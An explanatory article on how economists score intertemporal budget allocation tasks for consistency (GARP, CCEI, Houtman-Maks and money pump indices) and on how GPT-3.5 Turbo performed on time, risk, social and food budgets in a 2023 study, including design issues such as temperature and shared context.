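# Language models given intertemporal budget tasks: consistency scores, implied discounting and comparison with people

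## Dividing money between today and later, as a test for people and for language models

A budget allocation task is an economics experiment in which someone divides a fixed number of points between two things, at exchange rates set by the experimenter. When the two things are a payment now and a payment later, the task measures patience. Economists repeat it at many rates, check whether the person's choices are consistent with one another, and estimate how heavily that person discounts the future. Since 2023, researchers have also given these tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scored the answers with the same methods.

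### One round of the task

The chooser divides 100 points between today and a date one month later, in any split. Each point put on today returns 0.80 dollars in cash, and each point put on the later date returns 0.20 dollars, paid by a check that can be cashed in a month. Someone who puts 90 points on today and 10 on the later date gets 72 dollars now (90 × 0.80) and 2 dollars in a month (10 × 0.20). The most the chooser can get is 80 dollars today, by putting every point on today, or 20 dollars in a month, by putting every point on the later date.

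At these rates, every dollar moved to next month costs four dollars today. A patient person and an impatient one might well give the same answer, so an economist learns little from one round. The next round has new rates. A point might now return 0.35 dollars today or 0.90 dollars in a month, so waiting earns more. After a couple of dozen rounds, the economist can see how the split changes with the rates.

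The 90-and-10 example comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), who describe their work as the first study of a GPT model's economic rationality. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. They drew the two returns at random between $0.10 and $1 per point, with at least one at $0.50 or higher, and asked the model for 25 allocations. Researchers treat each set of 25, called a run, as one simulated subject.

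### Why divide a budget at all?

Discounting means valuing money less because it comes later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.97, a dollar due in a month is worth as much as 97 cents today. Compounded over a year, this is equivalent to an interest rate of about 44 percent.

The older way to measure a discount factor is to ask people a series of either/or questions, such as whether they would take 16 dollars today or 20 dollars in five weeks. The experimenter raises the reward for waiting step by step and notes where the person switches to waiting. If someone finds 16 dollars now and 20 dollars later equally good, the obvious interpretation is a discount factor of 16/20, or 0.80, over the five weeks.

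That reading assumes that 20 dollars are 1.25 times as good as 16. But for many people each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before, and economists call the strength of this effect curvature. If the value of a sum grows with its square root, for example, the same answer implies a discount factor of √16/√20, or about 0.89. The person would then be only about half as impatient as the first calculation suggested, and the either/or answer doesn't show which calculation is right.

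Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) addressed this problem in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*. Experiments with either/or questions often produced discount rates above 100 percent a year, far higher than people's actual saving and spending would suggest, and ignoring curvature pushes the estimates up. Earlier researchers had tried to fix this by giving the same people a set of gambles and estimating curvature from their choices. Andreoni and Sprenger instead let people divide the money. They called the method the convex time budget because a convex set includes every mixture of any two options in it, whereas an either/or question offers only the two extremes.

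In their experiment, 97 students in San Diego each divided 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date in each of 45 budgets. Someone with strong curvature tends to spread the money over both dates, while someone with none puts it all on whichever date offers the better deal. Varying the interest rate and the length of the wait lets the economist estimate both discounting and curvature from the same answers.

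Researchers still use the either/or form with language models. In *EconEvals* (2025), a collection of economic tests for such models, the model chooses on a user's behalf between $100 now and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers then calculate the annual interest rate that best fits the choices. This test is quick to run and its result is easy to read, but it has the ambiguity just described.

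### Present bias, curvature and corners

Some people put extra weight on immediate money, beyond any steady monthly discount. Economists call this present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger write it as a separate factor, β, which applies only when the sooner payment is immediate. Leaving out a term for the chooser's other spending, their formula for a choice between today and one month later is

$$U = u(x_{\text{today}}) + \beta\,\delta\,u(x_{\text{later}}), \qquad u(x) = \frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

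where δ is the monthly discount factor and ρ is the curvature parameter. (At ρ = 0 a logarithm takes the place of the power.)

If δ = 0.97 and β = 0.7, a value that earlier research had suggested for people, then a dollar in a month is worth 68 cents today, ignoring curvature. This person therefore prefers 80 dollars today to 100 dollars in a month. But if both payments are moved a year away, the person prefers 100 dollars in thirteen months to 80 dollars in twelve, because neither payment is immediate and only the 0.97 separates them. A year later, when the 80 dollars are available immediately, the person will want to switch to them.

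Another formula, hyperbolic discounting, produces a similar pattern without a special factor for today. It gives a sum x due after a delay d a present value of x/(1 + kd), where a larger k means stronger discounting. The first month of waiting therefore reduces the present value by a larger proportion than the thirteenth does. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which tests language models for several behavioral biases, uses this formula.

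To detect present bias, an experimenter has to vary the sooner date. Andreoni and Sprenger did so, with sooner payments due on the day of the experiment, one week later or five weeks later. Chen and colleagues gave their model only one pair of dates, today and one month later. With a single pair, β and δ always appear multiplied together in the formula, so they can't be estimated separately, however many rounds the model completes. If a model favors today in this task, the reason could be present bias or ordinary discounting.

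Curvature is easier to grasp from what it does to an allocation. Go back to the round that pays 0.80 dollars per point today and 0.20 in a month, and take choosers who do not discount at all:

| Curvature parameter ρ | Points on today | Points on later | Dollars today | Dollars in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each dollar counts the same) | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
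| Very large negative | about 20 | about 80 | about 16 | about 16 |

All four people are equally patient, yet their answers range from putting all the points on today to putting most of them on next month, so the number of points on today is not a direct measure of impatience.

The first row is a corner allocation, which puts the whole budget on a single date. Corners are common among people, making up roughly 70 percent of the answers in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment. They are less informative than splits, because putting all 100 points on today shows that the respondent preferred today at that rate, but not how strongly.

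### Choices that fit together

All these estimates assume that the chooser is pursuing some steady goal. Economists test that assumption with revealed preference, which treats choices as evidence of what someone prefers and looks for contradictions among them. If a person picks bundle A when a cheaper bundle B was on offer, and in another round picks B when A was cheaper, no stable ranking of the two can explain both choices. The standard rule against such contradictions is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, and an index called the CCEI grades how far a set of choices departs from it. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality* explains, for a task with bundles of milk and cookies, that someone who breaks the rule cannot be maximizing toward any single stable goal. GARP does not test whether the goal is a good one. A chooser who puts all 100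 points on the later date in every round, even at 0.20 against 0.80, gives up a great deal of money but still passes perfectly, because somebody who cared only about next month's payment would do the same. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which applied the test to a worm, states explicitly that passing does not require any reasoning.

The budgets must cross for the test to detect inconsistency, because two choices can contradict each other only if the chooser could have afforded each bundle when picking the other. Andreoni and Sprenger designed their budgets to estimate discounting. They mostly held the later value of a token at 0.20 dollars and lowered the sooner value, so that one budget lay inside the next. They note that without crossings they could not run a revealed preference test on their data. The random rates in the 2023 study do produce crossings.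 A budget whose tokens are worth more today than next month crosses one with the rates reversed, and 25 budgets with random rates give an erratic chooser many chances to make inconsistent choices.

### Risk, other people and food

Besides the time task, Chen and colleagues ran three others with the same points, number of rounds and rates, changing only the two options offered. Putting 90 points on the first option at a rate of 0.80 and 10 on the second at 0.20 yields the following in each of the four tasks.

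| Domain | The two things | What the 90-and-10 split pays |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Money today, money in a month | 72 dollars now and 2 dollars later |
| Risk | Asset A, asset B | 72 dollars or 2 dollars, each with a 50% chance |
| Social | Money for oneself, money for an anonymous other person | 72 dollars for oneself and 2 for the other |
| Food | Meat, tomatoes | 72 kg of meat and 2 kg of tomatoes |

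The arithmetic is identical in all four tasks, so a chooser who only does the arithmetic and ignores what the points buy should answer them all alike. If the answers differ, the description of the goods must have affected them.

### Running the experiment on a language model

Experimenters write the instructions for both human subjects and language models. With a model, they also set much of what would count as the subject's own character, which they have to take as given in a person.

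In their methods, Chen and colleagues identify the model they tested only as GPT-3.5-Turbo. That name covered more than one release during 2023, so two experiments that report it may have tested different models. In its March 2023 launch post, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI said that gpt-3.5-turbo would always point to its current recommended version, and that developers who needed a fixed version could request a dated release such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Rerunning the study on the original model is no longer practical. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of September 13, 2024 for the March and June 2023 releases, and October 23, 2026 for the last of the GPT-3.5 Turbo line. By November 2026, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

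A chat model takes a sequence of messages, each labeled with a role. The system message sets the general behavior, user messages carry the questions, and assistant messages normally hold the model's own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues used the system message to tell the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to choose the solutions it liked most. They also required an answer in every round, to keep the model from declining because it is an AI. They put the rules of the task in an assistant message, and the test questions and the 25 rounds in user messages. Before the rounds, they tested whether the model understood the task, for example by asking what the 90-and-10 split would pay, and found no misunderstanding in 25 trials of each question.

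A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely word, so the same input should give the same answer, or very nearly. Higher temperatures give less likely words more of a chance. Chen and colleagues used 0 for their main runs and also tried 0.5 and 1. Researchers cannot count on having this control with newer models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's error message shows a model that accepted only the default value of 1.

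Finally, the experimenter has to decide whether to send the earlier rounds along with each new question, because the model has no other memory of them. If it can see its earlier answers, it can repeat their pattern, so 25 consistent answers may partly reflect copying. Starting a new conversation for each round prevents this. Chen and colleagues sent their 25 rounds in an unbroken sequence, which they say they did to keep variation in the responses low.

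The payments are hypothetical, however carefully these settings are chosen. The model has no use for 72 dollars and does not experience the month's wait for the check to clear. Asked to explain an allocation at the familiar rates of 0.80 and 0.20, GPT-3.5 Turbo put 75 points on today and 25 on the later date. It justified the larger share partly by the need for flexibility in case of emergencies, although it had none to plan for. Its answer describes what a human decision maker might do, and may or may not resemble what the same model would do with a user's actual savings.

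Researchers who test people take care to avoid this problem. Andreoni and Sprenger delivered every payment, including the "today" ones, to the students' campus mailboxes, and gave them a professor's business card in case a check failed to arrive, so that doubts about the later money would not lead them to prefer the sooner money. The 347 Americans in Chen and colleagues' study had weaker incentives. Each received 6 dollars for taking part, and one in 30 also received a bonus, set by drawing one of their decisions at random. The bonus depended on what the person had chosen in the time, risk and social tasks, but it was a flat 50 dollars if a food decision was drawn, so their answers about meat and tomatoes were hypothetical too.

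## How a set of allocations is scored for consistency

Every consistency score depends on calculating how many points a bundle (a pair of payments) chosen in one round would have cost in another. The price of a dollar is the number of points needed to buy it. When a point returns 0.80 dollars today, a dollar today costs 1.25 points, and when a point returns 0.40 dollars in a month, a dollar in a month costs 2.5 points. The cost of any bundle can therefore be calculated at the rates of any round.

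### Revealed preference and GARP

Let pₜ stand for the two prices in round t and xₜ for the bundle of payments the chooser picked. The cost of that bundle, pₜ·xₜ, is 100 points, since the chooser spends the whole budget. Economists call xₜ *directly revealed preferred* to another chosen bundle xₛ when

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$$

This means the chooser could afford xₛ in round t but chose xₜ. If xₛ cost strictly less than xₜ, the preference is strict, because the chooser could have taken xₛ and spent the leftover points on more money.

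These comparisons can be chained. If someone picks A when B is affordable, and in another round picks B when C is affordable, then A is revealed preferred to C, even if no round offered both. GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₛ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xₜ.

A person can break the rule in just two rounds. In round 1, a point is worth 0.80 dollars today or 0.40 dollars in a month. In round 2, it is worth 0.40 dollars today or 0.80 dollars in a month. The table shows two people who give the same answer in round 2 but different answers in round 1.

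| | Inconsistent chooser | Consistent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: points on today / later | 30 / 70 | 70 / 30 |
| Round 1: dollars today / later | 24 / 28 | 56 / 12 |
| Round 2: points on today / later | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| Round 2: dollars today / later | 28 / 24 | 28 / 24 |
| Cost of the round 2 bundle at round 1 prices | 95 points | 95 points |
| Cost of the round 1 bundle at round 2 prices | 95 points | 155 points |
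| GARP | fails | holds |
| CCEI | 0.95 | 1 |

The inconsistent chooser took (24, 28) in round 1, although (28, 24) cost only 95 points and spending the five spare points on today would have made it (32, 24). In round 2 the same person took (28, 24), although (24, 28) cost only 95 points. These choices imply that each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, which no ranking allows. The consistent chooser's answers reveal a preference in only one direction, because (56, 12) exceeded the budget in round 2.

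With only two goods, there is no need to check long chains of choices. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1958 result that every GARP violation in this case contains a contradiction between just two choices, so for a run of 25 allocations it is enough to check the 300 pairs. With three or more goods, a longer chain can fail even when every pair is consistent, but this seems to be rare. When Dembo and colleagues had students make 50 choices each among three assets, every student who violated GARP also contradicted themselves in at least one pair.

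### Afriat's theorem

A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 sets GARP apart from other plausible consistency rules. It states that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function exists that all the choices maximize. (Concave here means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values.) It is easy to see that a utility maximizer never breaks GARP, but it is more surprising that such a function exists whenever the choices pass.

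The proof turns on a set of inequalities. The choices pass if it is possible to find, for every round, a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which is the value of one more point in that round, such that for every pair of rounds

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

For the inconsistent chooser, each bundle costs 5 points less than the chosen bundle at the prices where it was rejected, so the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For the consistent chooser, only the second inequality changes, to u₁ ≤ u₂ + 55λ₂. Setting u₁ = 10, u₂ = 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies both inequalities.

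Requiring the utility function in the theorem to be concave doesn't make the test stricter. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains that if choices from such budgets fit any utility function under which a slightly better bundle is always nearby, they also fit a concave one. Data of this kind therefore can't show that someone's preferences are not concave. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate and train AI systems, points out that many different utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. An economist therefore has to assume a particular formula for utility to get a discount factor from a run that passes the test.

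### The critical cost efficiency index

One slip in 25 rounds can be enough to fail GARP. The CCEI, short for critical cost efficiency index, is also Afriat's proposal, and it grades the failure by shrinking the budgets. Take a number e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only when

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e \, (p_t \cdot x_t)$$

Lowering e throws out comparisons, starting with the ones that were close calls. The CCEI is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP:

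$$\text{CCEI} = \sup\{\, e \in [0,1] : \text{the choices satisfy GARP at } e \,\}$$

In the worked example, each preference rests on a bundle that cost 95 points out of 100. The two preferences contradict each other until e is lowered to 0.95, so the CCEI is 0.95. Breaking one link is enough to remove a loop, so the score would still have been 0.95 if one of the bundles had cost 95 points and the other 60.

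Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that with a CCEI of 0.95, there is a utility function under which every chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper. They also explain that, at this score, for any well-behaved utility function there is at least one round in which the chooser could have done equally well with a budget about 5 percent smaller.

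Researchers often shorten this to a claim about waste. Dembo and colleagues, for instance, write of money left on the table. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the chooser could have reached more cheaply, but a person who breaks GARP is not maximizing any utility function. He constructs two purchases with a CCEI of 0.8, which would suggest 20 percent waste, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved 35 percent. Polisson and Quah's wording is longer but avoids this problem, and Echenique recommends it.

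He also shows that the index can fail to reflect how often a person is inconsistent. For example, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, might each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Bob is more erratic, but both have a CCEI of 0.8.

A smaller flaw, which Andrews notes, is that the CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a comparison holds with exact equality. Suppose a point returns 0.80 dollars today or 0.60 in a month, and the chooser puts all 100 points on today, for (80, 0). In another round the later rate is 0.40, and the chooser splits the points evenly, for (40, 20). These choices contradict each other, because someone who turned down (40, 30) for (80, 0) should not turn down (80, 0) for (40, 20). But (80, 0) uses exactly 100 points in both rounds, so shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the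 second comparison, and the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if prices vary continuously. Experimenters who round rates to the cent, as Chen and colleagues did, can't rule them out, so reporting the share of runs that pass GARP itself is useful.

### Three other indices

Researchers often report other indices alongside the CCEI to check that a result does not depend on one measure. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines three.

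The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of choices that together satisfy GARP. The inconsistent chooser made two choices, and dropping either one leaves a choice that satisfies GARP, so the index is 0.5. The index also distinguishes the two shoppers, with Alice scoring 0.9 and Bob 0.5.

The money pump index is the profit a trader could make from the chooser's contradictory choices, as a share of the chooser's spending. The trader buys (28, 24) for 95 points at round 1 prices and sells it to the chooser for 100 in round 2, then buys (24, 28) for 95 at round 2 prices and sells it to the chooser for 100 in round 1. The total profit is 10 points on 200 points of spending, so the index is 0.05.

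The minimum cost index is based on the smallest total gap in cost among the sets of revealed preferences that could be discarded to break every loop. Here, discarding either of the two preferences breaks the loop. The gap is 5 points out of 200, so the index is 0.025. Lower values of the money pump and minimum cost indices mean more consistency.

### Why a score needs a benchmark

On the two budgets in the example, 89 percent of random choosers pass GARP. A contradiction requires putting fewer than 33⅓ points on today in round 1 and fewer than 33⅓ on the later date in round 2. A random chooser does each a third of the time and both one time in nine. The average CCEI for random choosers is about 0.98, so the inconsistent chooser's 0.95 is worse than the random average.

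A theory that permits nearly any behavior gains little support when behavior agrees with it, so economists ask how much power a test has, meaning how likely it is to catch inconsistent behavior. The usual benchmark, which Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate choosers who pick uniformly at random along each budget line and count how many break GARP. The two-budget example has a power of only 11 percent, while 99.9 percent of random choosers failed on the 25 budgets of the 2023 GPT study. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) describe the same idea geometrically. They measure the fraction of all the combinations of choices permitted by the budgets that satisfies GARP, and call it the area, after the economist Reinhard Selten.

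Two measures subtract the random-chooser benchmark from the result. Predictive success is the share of subjects who pass GARP minus the share of random choosers who pass. If 95 percent of subjects passed on the two example budgets, predictive success would be 0.06, compared with about 0.95 on budgets where hardly any random chooser passes. The Selten score, as Chen and colleagues use the term, is one subject's CCEI minus the average CCEI of random choosers on that subject's budgets. The inconsistent chooser scores −0.03 and the consistent one +0.02, so two rounds barely distinguish either from a random chooser.

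Random picking is a crude model of carelessness, though, since real answers bunch at corners and even splits. Another approach builds artificial subjects by repeatedly drawing 25 choices from those the real subjects made, then counts how often the resulting mixtures violate GARP. A low count can mean either that the budgets make GARP hard to violate or that the subjects are so alike that mixing their answers creates few contradictions. Chen and colleagues point out this dependence on differences between subjects, and it matters when the "subjects" are a hundred runs of the same model.

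### Comparing scores across experiments

CCEIs from different experiments are not directly comparable, because more rounds mean more chances for a contradiction. An extra round can lower the score but never raise it, so someone who scores 0.97 after 50 rounds may well be more consistent than someone who scores 0.98 after ten.

The range of prices also affects how low the score can go. With rates of 0.80 and 0.40, reversed in the second round, a chooser who puts everything on the less rewarding date both times gets a CCEI of 0.50, the lowest possible score. With rates of 0.80 and 0.76, the same behavior gives a minimum of 0.95, which would be close to perfect in the first experiment.

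Adding goods tends to make the test less strict if the number of choices stays fixed. Crawford and Tian prove that, under mild conditions on prices, the share of possible behavior that passes GARP then approaches one as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, the share rises from 0.82 with two goods to about 0.95 with three. Andrews suggests that tests of language models could become more demanding in richer settings, because models can answer many more questions than people will. Given Crawford and Tian's result, an experimenter who adds goods would also need to add many budgets.

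The same person can look consistent in one setting and not in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,055 supermarket customers to make 22 risky budget choices, then scored the consistency of those choices and of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. Among another 302 customers, who did risk, social and food tasks in the same experimental format, scores on the different tasks were moderately correlated.

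### When the chooser picks from a list

Some experiments give the chooser a short list of options instead of letting them divide the points freely. Chen and colleagues, for example, offered 11 options per round, spaced 10 points apart along the budget line. The usual calculation assumes that the chooser could have picked any bundle within the 100-point budget, but a list offers only some of those bundles.

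Suppose the chooser in the worked example always wants to make the smaller of the two payments as large as possible. If allowed to divide the points freely, this person would take about 26.67 dollars at each date in both rounds, but the list for round 1 does not include that bundle. The best listed options are (24, 28) and (32, 24) in round 1, and (28, 24) and (24, 32) in round 2. Each pair ties because the smaller payment is 24 dollars in both options. Picking (24, 28) and then (28, 24) is consistent with the goal, yet a CCEI computed from costs is 0.95.

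Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with discrete options, the test needs the stronger assumption that extra money at either date always makes a bundle better. With steps of 10 points, the list format alone can't lower a consistent chooser's CCEI below 0.90, because any bundle that costs less than 90 points pays less at both dates than some option on the list.

Passing GARP also shows less when the options come as a list. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) extends Afriat's result to some budgets that are not straight lines, but finds that for others GARP may no longer be enough to guarantee preferences that favor mixtures. The random choosers used as a benchmark must pick from the same lists, because their odds of failing change with the format.

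### What GARP leaves untested about time

GARP doesn't refer to dates. Echenique applies Afriat's framework to money at different times just by interpreting "good" to include it. If an experimenter swapped the labels "today" and "in a month" throughout a completed run, the CCEI would stay the same, so the score doesn't distinguish patient people from impatient ones.

Impatience must be added as a separate assumption. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) does this by ranking payment streams so that receiving the larger amount earlier is better. By that standard, the inconsistent chooser already made a mistake in round 1 by taking (24, 28) when (28, 24) cost only 95 points. GARP cannot detect a violation until there is a second choice to compare.

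A perfect score does not show that a person discounts the future according to any standard formula. Suppose a chooser has 100 points, each worth 0.50 dollars at either date, and puts 90 on today, for 45 dollars now and 5 later. In the next round, the later rate drops to 0.40, and the chooser puts 80 points on today, for 40 dollars now and 8 later. These choices satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 102.5 points in the second round. But they don't fit any formula that adds a discounted value of later money to the value of today's, as long as each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. Under such a formula, having fewer dollars today and more later would make a dollar today worth at least as much as before relative to a later one, so the chooser would have no reason to buy more later dollars when they became more expensive. This is true at any discount factor, with or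 without present bias. Echenique describes the stricter axioms that such theories need, which all require prices and quantities to move in opposite directions in some sense.

A stricter standard can greatly reduce the share of people with high consistency scores. In the three-asset experiment of Dembo and colleagues, 63 percent of the students scored above 0.95 on the ordinary CCEI, but only 16 percent did when the utility function also had to take the form of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk.

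*Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2025) makes a similar comparison for time, using two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. It splits the efficiency index for exponential discounting into the product of the CCEI and a time consistency index, which measures whether households stick to their plans as time passes. The CCEI averaged 0.955, but the index for exponential discounting averaged only 0.798, mostly because of the time consistency index. The time task that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 Turbo can't produce this comparison, because it doesn't have the model choose again later.

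## Scores of language models on time, risk, social and food budgets

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo through the 25 rounds 100 times in each of the four domains, for a total of 10,000 allocations. They drew new random rates for each run. The model scored close to the maximum in all four domains, and most runs contained no contradictions.

### The 2023 baseline

| Domain | Mean CCEI | Runs with no GARP violation (of 100) | Mean price response |
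|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 95 | −0.984 |
| Time | 0.997 | 89 | −0.966 |
| Social | 0.997 | 81 | −0.951 |
| Food | 0.999 | 92 | −0.992 |

In 89 of the 100 time runs, none of the 300 pairs of choices conflicted. The model was more consistent on risk and food, which both had more runs without a conflict and a price response closer to −1. Only the social task had fewer conflict-free runs than time. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If the model were equally likely to pass the risk and time tasks, two sets of 100 runs would still fairly often differ by six or more passes. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 14-run gap between risk and social.

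The mean scores depend on both how many runs violated GARP and how severe the violations were. Five of the 100 risk runs violated it and lowered the mean by about 0.002, so those five must have averaged roughly 0.96. The same calculation gives about 0.97 for the 11 failing time runs and 0.98 for the 19 failing social runs. These figures are approximate because the published means have only three decimals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices therefore violated GARP more often when it divided money with another person than in the risk or time tasks, but less severely.

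In a typical time run that failed the consistency test, the contradiction involved about 3 points in 100. Rounding might explain some contradictions of this size. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the model always divided the points in multiples of 5, and rounding like this will sometimes produce a contradiction when two options are close. Consistency was also high on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

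In the sample replies at rates of 0.80 and 0.20, the model put 75 points on today in the time task, 80 on itself in the social task and 70 on meat in the food task. It cited its own return in the social task and the nutritional value of meat in the food task. These are single replies, so the 5-point differences from the time task may mean little.

All of these scores exclude cases in which the model refused to answer. The model sometimes refused even though it was instructed to answer in every round, and the researchers don't report how many times this happened in the main runs, at temperature 0. They report that 4.7 percent of responses were invalid at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1. Among valid responses, consistency was about the same at all three temperatures.

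### Did the model react to the rates?

A chooser can pass GARP while ignoring the rates, so Chen and colleagues also measured price response. In the time task, they ranked the 25 rounds of each run by the price of a dollar today relative to a dollar next month, then by how many dollars the model took today relative to next month, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 means that whenever money today became relatively more expensive, the model took relatively less of it.

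The average of −0.966 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure uses dollars instead of points. Suppose a point returns *a* dollars today or *b* dollars in a month. The relative price of money today is then *b*/*a*. A chooser who puts the same share *s* of the points on today in every round gets

$$\frac{x_{\text{today}}}{x_{\text{later}}} = \frac{s\,a}{(1-s)\,b} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{1}{b/a}$$

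The first factor, *s*/(1 − *s*), is constant, so the ranking by dollars is the exact reverse of the ranking by price. The price response is therefore −1, even though this person ignored the rates.

An even split in every round would have this effect, and so would always putting 0.1 points on today and 99.9 on the later date. The measure uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers adjusted any allocation that put everything on one date by 0.1 percent of the budget. Someone who always put everything on the later date could therefore also score close to −1.

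GPT-3.5 Turbo moved points toward the date with the better rate, although it stopped well short of putting all of them there. The curvature parameter estimated from its time-budget runs was about 0.47, whereas any fixed split implies 0.

### Random choosers and mixed runs

Only one in a thousand random choosers passed GARP on these budgets, so the model's predictive success (its pass rate minus theirs) was 88.9 percent for the time task, almost the same as its pass rate. Predictive success was 94.9 percent for risk, 80.9 percent for social and 91.9 percent for food.

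The model's average Selten score for time was 0.274, so random choosers facing the same budgets must have had an average CCEI of about 0.72 (the model's 0.997 minus 0.274). The Selten scores for risk, social and food were 0.279, 0.275 and 0.281, which also put the random average at about 0.72. Random choosers thus fell about 0.28 short of a perfect score, roughly a hundred times as far as the model did, so the budgets were clearly able to detect erratic choices.

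Chen and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial subjects, drawing 25 choices at random for each from those the model had made across its runs. This tests how alike the runs were, because mixing choices from different runs can produce inconsistency even when each run is consistent. In the worked example, a point returns 0.80 dollars today or 0.40 in a month in round 1, and the reverse in round 2. Suppose one person puts 30 points on today and 70 on the later date in both rounds, while another puts 70 on today and 30 on the later date in both. Each is perfectly consistent, but combining the first person's answer in round 1 with the second person's answer in round 2 produces the inconsistent chooser of that example, with a CCEI of 0.95.

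If the 100 runs had behaved like 100 people with different tastes, mixing their choices would have created many such contradictions. It created few:

| Domain | The model's own runs that violated GARP | Mixed runs that violated GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% |

In every domain, more than 95 percent of the sets that mixed answers from different human subjects violated GARP. But in the model's food task, 25 answers from many runs were almost as consistent as 25 from the same run, so the model seems to have followed nearly the same rule each time.

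Mixing made the most difference in the time task, where the violation rate more than doubled. The rule may have varied a little between runs of that task, or the odd answers may have been concentrated in a few runs and mixing spread them over many more. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Do 100 runs count as 100 subjects?

The 100 time runs all used temperature 0 and the same instructions, so they differed mainly in their rates. This is more like giving one person 100 versions of a test than giving the test to 100 people.

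The paper's statistical tests nevertheless treat each run as a separate subject. This is reasonable for estimating how often this model passes on budgets of this kind with this prompt. It passed 89 of 100 runs, so its true pass rate is probably between about 81 and 94 percent, and more runs would narrow that range. But for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is one, and even a thousand more runs would provide no information about other models or about the same model with different instructions.

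A higher temperature makes the runs less alike by adding randomness to each answer. In Chen and colleagues' results, the estimated curvature varied more between runs at higher temperatures, while the average estimates stayed about the same. Differences between people are more lasting, because some people tend to be patient in every round and others impatient.

### What the model could see while answering

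Chen and colleagues (2023) sent their 25 rounds in an unbroken sequence, which could have been one long message or a series of messages. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 12 published studies had run their experiments on models. They classify the 2023 study as a single-turn design, in which one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them together. Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong worked on both papers.

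A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If GPT-3.5 Turbo received all 25 rounds in one prompt, its input when it answered round 7 included all 25 pairs of rates and its own answers to rounds 1 through 6. In a multi-turn design, where each question arrives in a new message with the earlier conversation attached, the input would have included only the first seven pairs of rates and the same six answers. In a fresh conversation, it would have included only the rates for round 7.

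The difference matters because a model with its earlier answers in context can repeat their pattern. It might follow a different pattern just as consistently in another reply, and both replies would score 1.

The mixed runs combine answers from different runs, which could not influence one another. In the risk and food tasks, these answers were almost as consistent as answers from a single reply, so copying cannot be the main reason for the high scores there. Copying could explain more of the consistency in the time task, but almost three-quarters of the mixed runs in that task still passed GARP, compared with one in a thousand random choosers. Starting a new conversation for every round would test for copying more directly, but neither the 2023 study nor Wang and colleagues describe such an experiment.

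Choices that violate GARP can still have a CCEI of 1 when there is an exact tie. Andrews proved that such ties almost never occur if each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own round, but a model given several rounds in a shared context may not meet this condition. Chen and colleagues treat a CCEI of 1 as equivalent to passing GARP, so a few of the 89 clean time runs could in principle contain a violation that depends on an exact tie.

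### Risk and social budgets with newer models

Researchers have since given parts of the same experiment to other models. In *Learning to be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave GPT an established set of risk budgets and told it to respond either as a human decision maker or as a system that makes recommendations to customers. They used the answers as a baseline for testing whether the model could learn a person's preferences from a sample of that person's choices and recommend accordingly.

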